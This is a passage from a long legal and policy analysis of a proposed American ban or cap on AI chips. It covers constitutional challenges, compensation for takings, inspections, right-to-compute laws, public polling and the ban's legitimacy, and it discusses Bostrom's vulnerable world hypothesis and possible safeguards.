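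A domestic ban would probably still be vulnerable to the major questions doctrine, although The Regulatory Review argues that the doctrine looks weaker after the tariff case, where only Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on it. Three other Justices rejected the tariffs through an ordinary reading of the statute, without needing the doctrine. The three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs, but they had all applied the doctrine to domestic rules in earlier cases. Roberts also rejected an exception for emergencies, although only two Justices joined that part of his opinion.

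If an agency relied on an old law to ban AI chips, a court could strike down the ban after owners who obeyed had already lost their equipment. This happened with bump stocks, devices that help a semi-automatic rifle fire rapidly. In 2018 the federal firearms bureau decided that the existing ban on machine guns covered bump stocks, and it told owners to destroy them or hand them in. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), more than five years after the deadline for giving them up, the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover them.

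A president would need authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize data centres. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) because neither had given him that power.

Congress itself has much broader authority, because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban growing marijuana at home for personal medical use because home-grown supplies could affect the national market. The argument for federal power over AI chips is easier, since they are expensive and companies buy and sell them across the country.

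The law's wording would still matter because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the requirement that courts defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress should therefore write the threshold into the law or say plainly that an agency may set it. The agency would need this power if it had to lower a cluster cap as algorithms improved. The Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress may still delegate such power if it states a principle for the agency to follow.

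Criminal laws must also make clear what they forbid. Owners can check whether they comply with a cap stated as a total TPP. The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill is easier to challenge as vague, because two experts could disagree about whether a system is capable of disempowering humanity.

### When the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". An owner who wins a takings claim usually gets money, and the law stays in force. Such claims could therefore make a ban very expensive, as the earlier estimates of compensation show, but they probably couldn't stop it.

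Two Supreme Court cases mark the main boundary. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in Native American artefacts challenged a federal ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including feathers obtained lawfully before the ban. The Court found no taking, even though the traders had lost the most profitable use of their property, because they could still keep the objects, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to see them.

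*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme that kept raisin prices up by requiring growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the value of the raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of more than $200,000. The Court held that the programme was a taking, and that the government must pay when it takes goods just as when it takes land. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a limit on how many raisins farmers could grow might have cost them just as much without being a taking, so whether a measure is a taking depends on how the government imposes the loss as well as on its size.

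The table applies the two cases to AI chips.

| What the law requires | Closer case | Would the government owe payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling new chips | *Allard* | Probably not |
| Move chips to a monitored site but keep ownership | *Allard* | Probably not for the chips |
| Hand the chips above a cap to the government | *Horne* | Very likely |
| Hand over every chip | *Horne* | Very likely |
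| Destroy the chips or sell them abroad | Neither fits well | Uncertain |

Nvidia would have a weak claim to compensation under a sales ban, because it could keep its unsold stock and perhaps export it, and courts rarely treat lost future profits as property. Customers with contracts to buy its chips would probably have a weak claim too. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had arranged to buy steel cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

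A cluster cap is harder to classify because drafters could write it in several ways. If the laboratory could move its machines to a monitored building and use them remotely, a court would apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). It would consider how much money the laboratory had lost, whether the laboratory had reasonably relied on the old rules, and what kind of interference the law involved. Owners usually lose under this test. Monitoring equipment could raise a separate claim, because in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) the Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept even a small cable box was a taking. But the compensation for such a small intrusion would also be small.

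The dispute over orders to destroy or dispose of chips could involve far more money. The government would cite *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), in which a brewer got no compensation after the state banned the alcohol he made, because the state had acted against a public danger. Federal appeals courts have also rejected takings claims against bans on large gun magazines, partly because owners could alter the magazines or sell them elsewhere. Chip owners could answer that their chips mostly do harmless work and that nobody considered the chips dangerous when the owners bought them. That would be a good argument, but *Horne* would help them less if the government never received the chips. Congress could avoid years of litigation by promising payment in the law, as it did for nuclear material in 1946.

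European courts draw a similar distinction but put more weight on whether a measure is proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states control the use of property in the general interest if they strike a fair balance between the public and the owner. If a state takes ownership, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid for the guns but not for dealers' lost future business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a dealer's complaint about this in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000). A European chip ban that paid for surrendered machines would therefore have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, especially if it let hospitals and universities keep computing in supervised facilities.

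### Could inspectors enter without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But a warrant for a routine inspection is fairly easy to get, because the agency does not have to suspect anyone of a crime. It can instead show that it chose the site under a neutral plan, such as visiting every registered cluster once a year.

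Inspectors need no warrant in a few closely regulated industries, if the law limits when and how they search. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), even though hotels need licences and follow many rules. Data centres would probably not qualify when a ban began. However, a licence could require the owner to accept inspections, and large companies would have little choice but to agree if they wanted to keep operating. A challenge to inspections at large licensed sites therefore looks weak if the law sets clear limits, but surprise inspections of unlicensed offices would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

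Private homes have the strongest protection against searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents who suspected a man of growing marijuana under heat lamps pointed a thermal camera at his house from the street. The Court held that this was a search and required a warrant. Agents would likewise need a warrant to scan houses for the heat from racks of chips. Factories have less protection from aerial surveillance, since *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) allowed inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. The stronger protection for homes would matter little for clusters of 10,000 chips, but it would make a ban on possessing single graphics cards very hard to enforce.

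Compulsory registration can conflict with the right against self-incrimination. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun because registering it would have meant admitting to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration details against the person who supplied them, and the Court upheld the revised law. A chip law could include the same bar, or registration could open before possession became illegal. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, so only individual owners could raise this objection.

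### Is a limit on computing a limit on speech?

The claim that computing is speech comes mainly from the fight over encryption in the 1990s. The American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to send it abroad or, in many cases, to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him two to one, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

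These cases protect what programmers write, but a chip is a machine, so owners would have to argue that the government cannot restrict speech by restricting the tools people need for it. They could cite *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. They could argue that, for the same reason, the government may not single out the machines that people use to write, draw and do research.

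The free-speech argument probably fails against a cap based on chip speed and quantity. Minnesota's tax on paper and ink fell on the press in particular, whereas a chip cap would apply to weather models and protein simulations as well as to chatbots. Courts uphold a law that burdens speech incidentally if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied to a law that could close an app with 170 million American users, and unanimously upheld the law. The owner of one banned graphics card would have a better case than a cloud company, because the government would find it harder to explain why that card was dangerous.

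Restrictions on research are much more vulnerable to legal challenge. MIRI's draft would limit work on more efficient training methods, and a law that stopped researchers from publishing their results would restrict speech directly. The government has won such a case once, in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Courts might therefore uphold a chip cap but strike down the research limits that keep it useful.

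### The right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators want to protect computing before anyone tries to ban it. Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording is almost the same as that of the strictest test American courts apply in constitutional law, which governments often fail.

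The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) gives very broad protection. It defines computational resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and networks, and bases the right on the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. A compelling interest must be one "of the highest order" that less restrictive measures cannot achieve. The Act's examples include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. If Montana adopted a cap of 16 H100-equivalents, it could argue that preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, but it would struggle to show that the cap was necessary, because an owner could move the chips to Idaho.

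In *Right to Compute Explained*, Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for right-to-compute laws, argue that governments should punish harmful conduct and not restrict computing capacity. They would consider it an infringement for officials to tell a family that its home server was too powerful to run without approval. A register with a low threshold would come close to this. Supporters of a cap would reply that punishment after the fact is useless if the harm is a catastrophe.

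The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a non-profit that drafts model bills for state legislators, turned Montana's law into a template. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls the two essentially identical. However, ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* omits Montana's requirement for a risk-management policy wherever AI controls critical infrastructure. ALEC promoted the bill in a March 2026 guide for state lawmakers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

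Montana appears to be the only state that has enacted such a law. New Hampshire came closest to joining it. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows that the House passed a bill in March 2026, after a committee backed it 15 to 0, but the Senate sent it for further study in May. LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2026) shows that the House had already rejected CACR6, a proposed amendment to the state constitution, by voice vote on 7 January. An amendment would have been much harder for later legislators to undo.

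An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the session ends on 31 December, according to National Law Review's *Ohio Lame Duck Legislative Update* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists "possession" among the activities it protects. It would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still ban chips.

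A similar bill in the South Carolina General Assembly, the *Right to Compute Act* (2026), was still in committee in March 2026. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that an Idaho proposal failed in committee and that South Dakota was considering one.

None of these measures could stop Congress from banning the chips, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. By their own terms, Montana's Act and the model bill do not override federal laws, and they protect computing only for lawful purposes, which would no longer include keeping chips that Congress had banned.

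### What states could refuse to do

A state could still decline to help. In the leading case, *Printz v. United States* (1997), a Montana sheriff challenged a federal gun law that ordered local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. Congress could offer states money to help enforce a chip ban, but it could not require their police to search for clusters or their officials to run the register.

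A state could refuse to help enforce the ban, but it could not obstruct federal enforcement by hiding registered chips or arresting inspectors. In 2024, a federal appeals court struck down a Missouri law that declared several federal gun laws invalid and exposed police departments to fines for helping to enforce them. A state would also have to obey the ban for any chips it owns, because *Reno v. Condon* (2000) lets Congress apply a general rule to states and private businesses alike. The University of Texas, for example, would have to obey the cap even if Texas kept its police out of the search for chips.

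A refusal would matter more if the clusters were small. Federal inspectors could supervise the largest data centres themselves, but to find thousands of small ones they would want help from local police, who make up most of the country's law enforcement and know their own areas. Federal law has prohibited marijuana since 1970, yet shops sell it openly in about half the states because local police no longer stop them and there are too few federal agents to replace the police. A possession ban could fail in the same way in states that disliked it, even if every court had upheld it.

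## Would people accept the ban as legitimate, and should they?

A chip ban could fail even if courts upheld every part of it, because people might see no reason to obey it, as has happened with federal marijuana law in many states. A ban could also win wide support and still be unjustified. Polls suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down, but pollsters do not appear to have asked whether Americans would accept limits on owning chips.

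### Lawful, accepted and justified

A ban is legal if a body with the power to make it has followed the required procedure. It is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe it deserves their obedience, and in the normative sense if it really does. A rule can have any of these qualities without the others.

Polls found large majorities for banning bump stocks soon after a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, but the Supreme Court struck down the American ban because it had no legal basis. National Prohibition was legal, because the states had ratified a constitutional amendment, yet millions of Americans kept drinking and saw nothing wrong with it. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was unjust, even though it was legal and many white Americans thought they had a duty to help return people who had escaped from slavery.

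On the philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account, people should follow an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. This fits one part of the case for a chip ban. Scher and colleagues think the companies racing to build superintelligence are stuck in a collective action problem, since some of their leaders fear the result but expect a rival to build it if they stop. A ban on everyone would let those leaders do what they already think best. Raz's account gives a hospital that was never in the race much less reason to accept the ban. Other philosophers put more weight on whether people had an equal say in making the rule, which might matter more to the hospital.

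### Does fair treatment make people obey?

The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents to learn why people obey the law. In 1984 interviewers telephoned 1,575 people and asked what they thought of the police and courts, whether they had dealt with either in the past year, and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. A year later interviewers questioned a random 804 of them again, so Tyler could check whether people whose attitudes had changed also behaved differently.

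People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey the law. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair. They wanted neutral, honest officials who listened to them and treated them with respect, and they cared more about this than about winning. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler writes that personal morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy, and that both mattered regardless of what people thought about the risk of punishment. He adds that some Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking rules.

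Most people would probably see nothing immoral in owning a few computer chips, so few would obey a chip ban out of conscience, at least at first. The government would have to rely more on people's respect for whoever made the rule. It would also need the public's help, because informants and whistleblowers are among the few ways to find small clusters. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, surveyed New Yorkers about compliance, cooperation with the police and willingness to give the police more power. They found that legitimacy strongly influenced how the public responded to the police, and that it came mainly from fair procedure.

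Later research makes the practical lesson less certain. Surveys can show that people who feel fairly treated by the police also obey the law more, but this may be because law-abiding people think better of the police. A 2017 review by the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that the evidence had not established that fair treatment causes compliance. Experiments have had mixed results. When Australian police followed a more respectful script at random breath-test stops, drivers thought better of them. A similar Scottish trial found no such benefit, and drivers' trust in the officers seems to have fallen slightly.

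Tyler also studied individuals and minor offences, and relied on people's reports of their own behaviour. Fair procedure might persuade more university laboratories to register their chips, but nothing in his results suggests that it would persuade the last few owners, and even one of them could cause a chip ban to fail.

### What the polls asked

Polls have found majorities against superintelligence for at least three years. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports one from 2023. Aguirre's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, got a similar result in autumn 2025. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll on the bill itself by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm.

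People are much less keen on stopping AI altogether (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), but they do think it is moving too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The poll questions closest to hardware are about data centres. *AJC poll* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) covers Georgia, and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) gives the results of a national poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. The table paraphrases the questions.

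| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said never, or only once proven safe and controllable |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence for good? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
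| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Should AI development stop or slow down? | Very few would stop it completely |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| University of Georgia | 7–15 October 2026 | 1,000 likely Georgia voters | Build more data centres for AI? | 61% oppose |
| Ipsos | Reported October 2026 | American adults | Build new data centres? | About two-thirds oppose |

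The support crosses party lines. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republicans backed the two prohibitions, compared with 72% of Democrats. But that poll combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. In the CBS poll a week or so later, most Americans said that the country needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. A person can hold that view and also want safety rules first, but would probably not support a halt that lasted decades.

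None of these polls asked whether a person or a company should be allowed to own AI chips, and no other published poll appears to have done so. Support for an aim often falls when people are told what achieving it would require. In a 2018 poll, 57% of Americans said they would pay $1 a month to fight climate change, but fewer than three in ten would pay $10. If 68% of voters want to ban superintelligence and nobody else would accept chip limits, the limits would lose majority support once a little over a quarter of that 68% rejected them. A useful poll would describe the actual rule. It might ask whether a university with 24 chips should have to hand over eight of them or let inspectors in, and whether respondents would answer differently if the armed forces were exempt.

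Opposition to data centres is poor evidence of whether people would accept the ban, since Georgians gave much the same reasons for it as the voters who passed local limits in November. Public opinion may also change. In the Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally, and Barnett expects people to resist limits more as they depend more on AI at work and in their private lives. He also warns that AI companies could use their systems to persuade the public, and mentions a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site attacking its critics.

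### The argument for a ban

Majority support would not by itself make a ban right. The case that it would be right has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. Building such AI requires large numbers of chips.
3. Milder measures would fail to prevent it.
4. The burden on owners and users is proportionate to the danger.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. The argument could still hold at those odds, because a large enough harm can justify acting on less than even odds. But it needs all four premises, so evidence for one cannot make up for another being false.

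Scher and colleagues distinguish disasters that humanity could probably survive, such as cyberattacks, mass unemployment or an engineered disease, from AI taking control permanently. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A sceptic can point out that the other 62% thought it less likely, that no respondent had a tested way to estimate the risk, and that people who find the danger convincing are more likely to make a career of it. Supporters of the ban can reply that a government should wait for less proof when it would have no chance to correct a mistake. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, takes this kind of view. Common Dreams reports that he considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI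 kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The possibility of an irreversible disaster is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution if nobody checked the other three premises.

Today's methods need chips, but Scher and colleagues accept that other ways of building AI might need far less computing, and that their plan would fail if one of these succeeded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that restricting materials is a great way to reduce some threats but useless when the materials are already everywhere or too many parts of the economy need them. By that standard, large clusters are suitable for restriction and gaming cards mostly are not. A defender of the ban can fairly reply that chips only have to be necessary for long enough to make AI safe, so a control that works for five years is still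 worth having if somebody uses that time well.

The most doubtful premise is that milder measures would fail. Taylor Barkley, the campaigner for right-to-compute laws, argues in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that they would work. He regards a computer as an amplifier of human thought, like the abacus and the slide rule, and the freedom to use one as an extension of rights people already have. He concludes that governments should presume computing is lawful and add safeguards once they know of a specific harm. He also thinks a rule against harmful conduct will stay useful longer than a technical limit based on today's assumptions. A fixed chip cap is a strong example because it goes out of date quickly.

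The earlier reply was that punishment would come too late after a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues also doubt that society could build defences in time. AI might eventually help secure every important computer system, for instance, but AI that can attack those systems would probably arrive before that work was finished. Both replies are good objections to relying on punishment alone, but weaker objections to a law that limits training and puts inspectors in the largest data centres while leaving everyone else's chips alone. Scher and colleagues would say that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. But nobody has yet tried the narrower law, and a government should have some evidence that it falls short before searching universities for clusters of 24 chips.

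Whether the ban is proportionate depends on its design. Requiring a company with 100,000 chips to admit inspectors is a small burden compared with the danger that Scher and colleagues describe. Taking a student's graphics card would do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence today. The best objection is that counting chips leaves out a heavier burden, the research restrictions that would have to accompany the cap. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to restrict only work that makes general AI more capable, sparing specialised systems. But the same discovery can improve both kinds of system, so officials would have to decide what scientists may study before anyone knew what the work would lead to.

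### How much surveillance could the danger justify?

Bostrom makes the most careful case for intrusive prevention. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good for humanity, but one might be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at stopping individuals from causing harm and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

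Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Censorship would fail, because other people would rediscover the method. Punishment would fail too, because more than one person in a million might plausibly destroy a city whatever the penalty. The government would have to catch people while they were preparing. In the most extreme version Bostrom describes, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings continuously, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if this system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

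A chip ban would not need surveillance this intrusive as long as dangerous training requires thousands of chips. It would come closer to needing it if someone could train a dangerous model at home. Scher and colleagues call monitoring home computers "certainly not morally desirable", and they are unsure whether it is even possible. Bostrom's argument therefore gives them a good reason to act early, since modest controls on large clusters and research now might spare everyone far more intrusive ones later.

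But a chip ban does not yet meet the conditions of Bostrom's argument. The policing he has in mind would suppress actions that over 99% of people strongly disapprove of, such as destroying a city. Owning chips or training a model does not draw that level of disapproval, and even the ban on superintelligence had only 68% support. Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make everyone more cautious about what they say. He considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, since nobody could create one overnight, but admits that its existence alone would make oppression more likely. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

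Critics also question Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis itself. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is weaker against MIRI's case, because Scher and colleagues mainly fear that well-meaning developers will lose control of what they build. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His warning applies to a chip ban because the agency enforcing it could itself become dangerous.

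### Who would keep the chips?

A cap would let ordinary owners keep 16 chips outside supervised buildings, while a few licensed companies and government agencies ran millions inside them. Google already has far more computing power than any citizen, but today anyone with enough money is allowed to buy more. A ban could turn that difference in wealth into a difference in legal rights. Existing models are good enough to read private messages, write propaganda or search for weaknesses in computer systems, so a government that kept its clusters could use these models against the public even if nobody trained new ones.

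MIRI's plan would give a government tools it could abuse, including central control of computing and the tracking of researchers. Scher and colleagues still think the present course is worse, because a private company is likely to build the first superintelligence and one to ten people might control it. Aguirre thinks that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build such systems, and that a few chief executives are now deciding for everyone.

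This is a strong reply to anyone whose alternative is an unregulated race. It is weaker against people who want to limit the largest companies without a general cap on chips, since their plan would also restrain those chief executives. It fails completely if the government exempts its own AI projects from the training limits, because citizens would have given up computing power while officials built what the ban was meant to prevent.

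### Why this ban would be hard to defend in public

Governments often act while experts disagree, but the disagreement usually narrows as evidence arrives. Barnett thinks it may not narrow here, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and people may recognise it only after passing it. He therefore advises governments to act early. But the earlier they act, the less evidence they can show a chip owner who doubts the danger is real.

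Some of the evidence would also be secret. It might come from spies in foreign laboratories or from companies' confidential tests, and a full description of a dangerous training method could help someone use it. Bostrom considers what would have happened if the United States had banned nuclear physics without giving its reasons. Physicists who had lost their jobs would have tried to guess the reasons, and some would have succeeded. Secrecy can therefore reduce trust in a ban without keeping the dangerous information from getting out.

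If the ban succeeded, people would see no sign that it was working. With CFC controls they could, because the gases became scarcer in the air. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic should still think so after five quiet years under a fully effective chip ban, because nobody would have built superintelligence whether it was dangerous or not. The ban's costs, however, would be visible throughout. Similarly, engineers spent years fixing computers that might misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the warnings about the "millennium bug" had been exaggerated.

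The rule would also have to tighten after people had accepted it. To keep up with threefold yearly progress, MIRI's cap would have to fall below the capacity of a single RTX 5090 gaming card after about 3.3 years, or after about 19 months if progress were tenfold. A voter who supported the original law because it affected only institutions could later find that it covered a teenager's gaming computer. Restrictions on research might delay this, but the public would then have to accept tighter control of scientists.

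### Which safeguards would help?

Congress could pass the ban as a statute instead of leaving it to a presidential order. Owners could then testify before the rule applied to them, opponents in Congress could vote against it, and a later majority could repeal it. Tyler's findings suggest that this would make the ban easier to accept, even for people who lost the argument. A statute is probably also the best way to handle disagreement among experts, because someone has to decide and voters can remove legislators who decide badly. But Congress would start with little trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, so a bipartisan vote would help more than a narrow one. A statute also wouldn't resolve the problem of secret evidence or prevent a majority from treating a minority unfairly.

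Published criteria would address the fear that officials will keep tightening the rule at will. The law could specify how an agency must measure algorithmic progress each year and let it lower the cap by no more than that factor. It could also set a floor, so that extending the ban to ordinary home computers would require a new vote in Congress. A floor would protect people's privacy but leave a gap in the ban once home computers became powerful enough to be dangerous.

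The criteria should also cover how the ban ends. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI safety problems and agree on which methods work. They leave the details open and say world leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Those are reasonable concerns, but each added condition makes it less likely that the ban will ever end, and a government that enjoyed its new powers could keep naming new problems in order to hold on to them.

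If the ban has an expiry date, it lapses unless Congress renews it, so supporters have to make their case again with whatever evidence has appeared. This is useful when success looks like nothing happening, but legislators may see five quiet years as proof that the law was unnecessary. Congress passed a ban on assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, then let it lapse. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Companies could also plan for the expiry date and resume large training runs the day after.

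Renewal votes can become a formality, too, especially when the evidence is secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government obtain business records in terrorism investigations and would expire unless Congress renewed it. From 2006, a secret court interpreted it to let the government collect records of nearly every American's phone calls. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, when the public didn't know about this interpretation. Opponents got a proper hearing in open court only after Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the programme went beyond what the law allowed.

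That history suggests that independent reviewers of a chip ban should be able to see classified evidence, hear from technical experts who disagree with the agency, and publish their conclusions, even if they must withhold details. An advocate with security clearance could argue the chip owners' side. Independent review would help with secret evidence more than any other safeguard. It would not resolve the disagreement about the danger, since well-informed reviewers could still differ, and the public would have to trust people who could not fully explain their reasons.

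Applying the same rules to the government is the most direct protection against it keeping the chips it takes from everyone else. MIRI's draft does this in part, since its training limits bind governments as well as companies. A national law could do the same and send inspectors with security clearance into military data centres. The armed forces would object that rivals might learn their secrets, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that the inspections were real. Even if the training limits applied equally to everyone, the government would still have large clusters for running existing models, so the law would need separate limits on using them for surveillance.

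Compensation would spread the cost more fairly between chip owners and the taxpayers who are supposed to benefit from the ban. But it cannot make up for a treatment that a patient never receives, or a line of research that a scientist may no longer pursue. It also does not show that the ban is justified, because a government can pay a fair price for something it had no good reason to take.

Guaranteed access to monitored computing would return some of what people had lost. Bostrom recommends something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. If the United States reserved 1% of its 14 million H100-equivalents for the public, it could replace the clusters of about 5,800 laboratories with 24 H100s each. Users would need published rules on who gets time, a way to appeal refusals, and limits on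 what the operator may record about their work. Otherwise a researcher studying police misconduct, for example, might have to work on a machine that the government could watch or switch off. As the cap fell, this access would become more valuable, and whoever ran the machines would gain more power.
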